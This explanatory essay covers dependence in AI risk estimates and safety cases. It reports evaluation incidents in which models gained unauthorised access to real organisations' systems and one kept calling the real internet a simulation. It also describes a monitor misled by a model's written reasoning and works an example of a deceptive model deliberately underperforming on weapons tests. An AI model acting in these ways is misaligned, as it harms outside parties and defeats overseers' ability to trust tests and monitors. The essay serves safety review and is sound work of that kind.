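An expert may also leave a question blank. The philosopher David Wallace didn't give a probability for the sixth premise. His other five answers multiply to 1.7%, so his total is between 0 and 1.7%.

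Analysts can also ask experts directly about dependence. Christoph Werner and colleagues reviewed the methods in a 2017 paper, *Expert Judgement for Dependence in Probabilistic Modelling*. Besides conditional probabilities and correlations, an analyst can ask for a concordance probability, with a question such as "Pick two AI models at random. If one is better at writing malware, how likely is it that the same one is better at avoiding detection?" An answer of 50% means no link, and 100% means the two rankings always match. If both skills follow bell curves, 67% corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Many people would find this easier than estimating a correlation.

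The analyst should check the answers during the interview, so that the expert can correct them right away. In the hospital example, the model failed to refuse 10% of the time and the filter missed 20% of harmful emails. If an expert said that 70% of the emails the filter misses would also get past the refusals, both safeguards would fail together 14% of the time. That is impossible when the refusals fail only 10% of the time, so the expert's answer can be at most 50%.

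### Two wordings, 69 years apart

An expert's view of the whole also depends on how the question is worded. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but the year was 2116 when they asked about every occupation instead of every task. In their 2022 survey, the corresponding years were 2060 and 2164.

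Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation of occupations should come no later than full automation of tasks, but the forecasts put it later. AI progress has since made the later dates look especially strange, though the inconsistency would matter in any year. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no one had to reconcile the answers. An analyst who asked the same person both questions could then ask which answer that person would keep.

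Superforecasters produced a similar gap. They gave an 80% chance that AI of the kind in Carlsmith's first premise would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by then. Carlsmith accepted that the definitions differ enough to allow both answers, but questioned whether the difference explains so large a gap.

### Keeping each person's answers together

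The cyber risk models sample one expert at a time instead of combining several experts' answers stage by stage. The reviews of Carlsmith's report show how much this choice can matter.

One commentator calculated the correlations between reviewers' answers to Carlsmith's six premises and found that 13 of the 15 pairs were positively correlated. If each sign were an independent coin toss, at least 13 would be positive only 0.4% of the time. But the commentator warned readers to put almost no trust in this result. The coefficients are not independent, because they come from the same few people. The calculation also left out one reviewer and filled in Soares's missing answers by splitting his combined figures evenly between stages. The commentator also wondered whether the post would have included the result if it had been the opposite.

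Even a solid result would not show that any reviewer had underestimated how the stages depend on each other. A pessimist can give high probabilities to all six stages and be perfectly consistent. The correlations matter for a different reason, which is that they change what happens when an analyst combines people. Ten reviewers, including Soares with his quick six-stage figures, gave a number for every premise. Their answers produce very different totals depending on the method:

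| Method | Total |
|---|---|
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the ordinary average | 17% |
| Average each premise across people, then multiply | 7.6% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the median | 6.3% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the geometric mean | 1.8% |

The second method gives the same average as inventing imaginary experts by picking a reviewer at random to supply each answer. Many of these experts would combine Soares's view of alignment with Thorstad's view of disempowerment, a position that nobody in the group holds.

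When the product of a group's median answers differs from its median total, that doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. In May 2023, the superforecasters' medians multiplied to 0.2%, below their median total of 1%. In an earlier round, before they discussed the questions, the medians multiplied to 0.9%, above the median total of 0.3%.

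*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) mixed answers in this way. It used Carlsmith's structure and drew each stage's probability separately from a range of people's estimates to create many synthetic forecasts. The geometric mean of these forecasts was about 1.6%. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, because a few very high forecasts pull up the ordinary average.

The clearest objection came from a commenter on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, who argued that a geometric mean is the wrong way to combine probabilities across possible worlds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is 50% and a 50% chance that it is 0.5%. The chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, about 25%, but the geometric mean is 5%. Geometric means are also very sensitive to tiny answers. Removing Thorstad from the ten reviewers raises their geometric mean from 1.8% to 6.3%,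 while their ordinary average rises from 17% to 19%.

Mixing different people's answers does not explain the 1.6%. If everyone answers every question, the geometric mean is the same whether or not the analyst keeps each person's answers together, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Mixing does change the ordinary average and the spread, and it can change the share of forecasts below 3%.

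Other readers objected that Carlsmith's structure needs an unusual number of things to go wrong, and that allowing for other structures would probably raise the estimate. Also, if half of a group puts the risk at 50% and half at 0.5%, that disagreement doesn't by itself mean that half of the possible worlds are dangerous. Bates's recommendation to spend more effort on finding out whether the risk is high or low is still useful, whichever average is right.

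### Should the whole or the parts win?

The argument for trusting an expert's direct estimate of the total is that it can include routes nobody listed and links between stages that the expert can't put into numbers. Kokotajlo and Garfinkel both thought the totals they got by multiplying their stage estimates were too low, and neither was being careless.

But a direct estimate can be just as unreliable. Carlsmith's own direct estimates varied tenfold, and participants in Irvine's experiments tended to average probabilities when they should have multiplied them. Carlsmith also points out that using very few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in one method does not make the alternative better.

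The estimates for individual premises also show where people disagree. The superforecasters' total was 1% and Carlsmith's was 5%, but the superforecasters gave higher probabilities to the first three premises, which multiply to 42% against Carlsmith's 21%. Their doubts were all about the last three, which multiply to 0.5% against his 25%. The sixth premise was partly an ethical question, which was one reason Carlsmith gave for not deferring to them. A developer could avoid that dispute by ending its risk estimate at the loss of human control.

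The analyst should give the stage estimates more weight when they are based on tests or records and the outcome requires every stage. The expert's direct estimate of the total deserves more weight when the stage estimates are guesses and the expert can name a route to the outcome or a link between stages that they miss. An expert who can't explain the gap gives the analyst no reason to prefer either number. The safety case should then report both and compare the higher one with the risk limit. Under a limit of 1%, Garfinkel's product of 0.4% would pass and his expected 2% would fail, so a developer who reported only one would be deciding for the reviewer.

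## How can a finished safety case be checked for shared assumptions?

A reviewer usually receives a safety case as a finished tree, with the main claim at the top, subclaims below it and evidence at the bottom. The tree links each piece of evidence to the claim it supports but not to evidence in other branches, so it doesn't show when two branches rely on the same instrument, person or belief.

### One faulty instrument

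Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, describe a real safety case that had already been issued when a piece of test equipment was found to have been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, and those tests supported claims across much of the argument.

Engineers often look for weak points by lowering their confidence in one item at a time and seeing how far confidence in the top claim falls. This method, called sensitivity analysis, can miss a shared fault. Suppose either of two tests would be enough to support a claim, each gives 90% confidence in it, and the doubts about the two tests are assumed to be independent. Together the tests give 99% confidence, and discarding either one lowers this only to 90%, so neither looks critical. But if both tests used the same faulty meter, the claim has no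 support.

Hobbs and colleagues propose attaching extra facts to each piece of evidence:

- who produced it and who approved it
- the serial number of any equipment used
- when the author submitted it and when the approver signed it
- whether the approver checked the content or only that colleagues had followed the process
- how long the document is, and whether it is formal, semiformal or informal

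A program can then find all the items that share an entry, lower confidence in them together and recalculate the top claim.

Hobbs and colleagues tried this on a realistic but artificial safety case for a train control system, with 105 claims, strategies and pieces of evidence. The program flagged a fictional approver, Jane Green, for signing off a 29-page report within three hours of its submission. Green had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and casting doubt on those approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 68%. The paper doesn't state how much the program reduced confidence in each approval, so the 68% shows that the case depends heavily on one person but doesn't measure the risk. A second reviewer could fix this weakness with little extra work.

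The program finds brittle points but does not correct the original confidence figure, which comes from formulas that treat the branches as independent. Hobbs and colleagues found it tedious to enter the facts by hand, although a company could take them from its document control system. They also point out that staff could get around the time check by leaving a report unread for a couple of days before approving it.

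### Tests that reached the internet

AI developers ran into a similar problem in 2026. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. In all four, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside company called Irregular, had a live connection that neither company knew about.

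Several protections depended on the belief that the environment was sealed:

| Protection | How it depended on the seal | What happened without the seal |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against hacking | Anthropic left them off to measure the models' full ability | Nothing blocked the models' actions |
| The prompt | It described the environment as sealed and set no limits on where to search | Models treated real systems as part of the exercise |
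| Monitoring | Tests with fictional targets looked low-risk, and Anthropic mostly reviewed samples afterwards | The incidents went unnoticed for months |

Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

The open connection was one failure, but *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, found that the models had also behaved recklessly. Claude Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that it was on the real internet, but it kept describing a simulation in its written reasoning. When researchers replayed the run with stronger evidence, the model stopped only once that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

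Multiplying separate estimates of the chance of an open connection and the chance of reckless behaviour would probably have given too low a figure, because the false statement in the prompt linked the two. A model told it has no internet access has a reason to treat real systems as fake.

The model's written reasoning was also a shared source of evidence. In July, Anthropic used it to judge what the models had believed, and concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims from it. One of its monitors also relied too much on written reasoning. When Anthropic later ran the monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% with it removed.

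Failures at different companies also had the same cause. Semafor reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Because all three companies depended on the same supplier, clean test records at all three would have been weak evidence that the environment was sealed.

Reading a sample of transcripts would rarely have revealed the problem. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, so a reviewer who read 100 random transcripts would have had at most a 1% chance of seeing one. Trying to reach the internet from inside the environment would have tested the assumption directly. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

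Anthropic also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the environment and the model can get online, but the factual statement would then be false.

### A model that hides what it can do

One branch can also depend on another because its evidence is meaningful only if the other branch's claim is true. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) sketch a safety case whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. One branch covers capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers deceptive alignment (good behaviour that hides different aims). Both cite controls during development, during deployment and afterwards.

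Their text doesn't discuss how the branches depend on each other, but the dependence is strong. A deceptive model might deliberately do badly on a weapons test, so a low score supports the first branch only if the second branch's claim is true.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability and, if it has the capability, a 10% chance of hiding it. A test that detects the capability 95% of the time when the model isn't hiding it, and never when it is, finds nothing.

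| Model | Probability before the test | Chance of a clean result | Product | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not capable | 0.80 | 1 | 0.800 | 96.5% |
| Capable, not hiding it | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.009 | 1.1% |
| Capable and hiding it | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 | 2.4% |

The chance that the model is capable falls from 20% to 3.5%. An analyst who ignored the possibility that the model is hiding its capability would get 1.2%, about a third of the correct figure. Most of the remaining risk comes from the worst case, in which the model is both dangerous and deceptive. A better test of the same type would not help much, because even one that never missed an openly capable model would leave a 2.4% risk.

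Evidence that doesn't rely on the model's cooperation would help more. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for relying too much on tests of the finished model, and want developers to include evidence from decisions made throughout development. For example, a developer could remove weapons-related material from the training data. A record of the removal would still be good evidence even if the model were deceptive, although Feakins and colleagues accept that the volume of data makes complete removal impossible.

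Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) states a shared assumption openly. Its first claim about misalignment is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to undermine oversight without detection. For several later claims, the report uses the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that serious misalignment is rare, which works only if the first claim is true. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. Because the assumption is a separate claim, a reviewer can ask what happens to all the later claims if it is false.

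### A check in five steps

A reviewer can apply the same question to any finished safety case:

1. List every assumption and data source under each claim.
2. Mark those that appear under more than one claim.
3. Ask what would defeat several claims at once.
4. Recalculate the total with that assumption false.
5. Report the range that the Fréchet bounds allow, beside the best estimate.

As at Browns Ferry, the first list should describe the system as it actually runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those chats went unfiltered for eleven months. A safety case that assumed they were covered would be wrong wherever it relied on the filters.

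Suppose a developer has three safeguards against requests for phishing emails: the model's refusals, an output filter and a monitor that watches for suspicious accounts. Each fails 5% of the time. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together 0.05³ of the time, or 0.0125%. The reviewer lists what the three estimates depend on:

| Assumption | Refusals | Output filter | Account monitor |
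|---|---|---|---|
| The test requests resemble real attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The main model's training covers this kind of request | Yes | Yes | No |
| The account records are complete | No | No | Yes |

The first assumption appears under all three safeguards and the second under two. The reviewer asks the developer's staff what would happen if real attacks looked quite different from the test requests, and they conclude that all three safeguards would fail. They put the chance of such a difference at 2%, so it accounts for 2 percentage points of each safeguard's 5% failure rate.

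With the assumption false, joint failure is certain. With it true, which has a 98% chance, each safeguard fails 0.03 ÷ 0.98, or 3.06%, of the time. If those remaining failures are independent, then:

P(all three fail) = 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.0306³ = 0.02003

Joint failure therefore has a probability of about 2%, which is 160 times the figure that assumes independence. Almost all of it comes from the shared assumption, and the total is very sensitive to even a small shared part:

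| Shared part of each 5% failure rate | All three fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0125% | The same |
| 0.1 points | 0.11% | 9 times |
| 0.5 points | 0.51% | 41 times |
| 2 points | 2.0% | 160 times |
| All 5 points | 5% | 400 times |

If nobody can estimate how likely the assumption is to be false, the reviewer can work backwards from the limit on joint failure. If that limit is 0.1%, the chance that the assumption is false can be at most about 0.09%. The developer then has to explain why it is more than 99.9% sure that its test requests resemble real attacks, which is easier to discuss than a correlation.

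The fourth step needs some care because, as with sideclaims, a false assumption doesn't always defeat everything that rests on it. Suppose that when real attacks differ from the tests, each safeguard fails half the time, independently of the others. The probability that all the safeguards fail together is then 0.26%, about 20 times the figure if their failures were independent overall.

For the fifth step, the Fréchet bounds show that three safeguards that each fail 5% of the time could all fail together from 0 to 5% of the time. Finding the shared assumption narrows this range. If the assumption has a 2% chance of being false, and all three safeguards would fail if it were, the range becomes 2% to 5%.

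The range also shows whether dependence is worth investigating further. Under a limit of 6%, the safety case passes even at the top of the range. Under a limit of 1%, it fails even if the remaining failures are independent, so the developer has to improve the safeguards or find better evidence for the shared assumption. Under a limit of 3%, the result depends on how the remaining failures are linked, so the reviewer should investigate that next.

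The reviewer should repeat the check when the system or its surroundings change. Irregular had believed that the fictional company in one of its tests matched no real one, but the name turned out to belong to a real website. Irregular now recommends checking names before each run, because people constantly register new ones and an earlier check may no longer hold.

### Causes that nobody listed

The check can't find dependence through a cause that nobody has listed. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the list of links could be endless. For example, two tests might use different meters that contain parts from the same supplier, and that supplier might have poor quality control. Reviewers have to stop somewhere, so they may miss a shared fault.

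Reviewers who see only the finished document can check only the assumptions its writers thought to include. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers in that position can trace an assumption through the argument, but can't test facts such as whether an environment is sealed.

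Access to the underlying records helps reviewers find shared assumptions. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident. The company found them only while gathering material for METR's separate investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But this search looked for a known problem, internet access, so it could have missed a different kind of shared cause.

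The upper Fréchet limit of 5% holds even if the safeguards share unlisted causes of failure, but only if the separate estimates are right. If the test requests miss a whole type of attack, each safeguard's true failure rate might be 15%, and the probability of joint failure could then also be as high as 15%, three times the limit.
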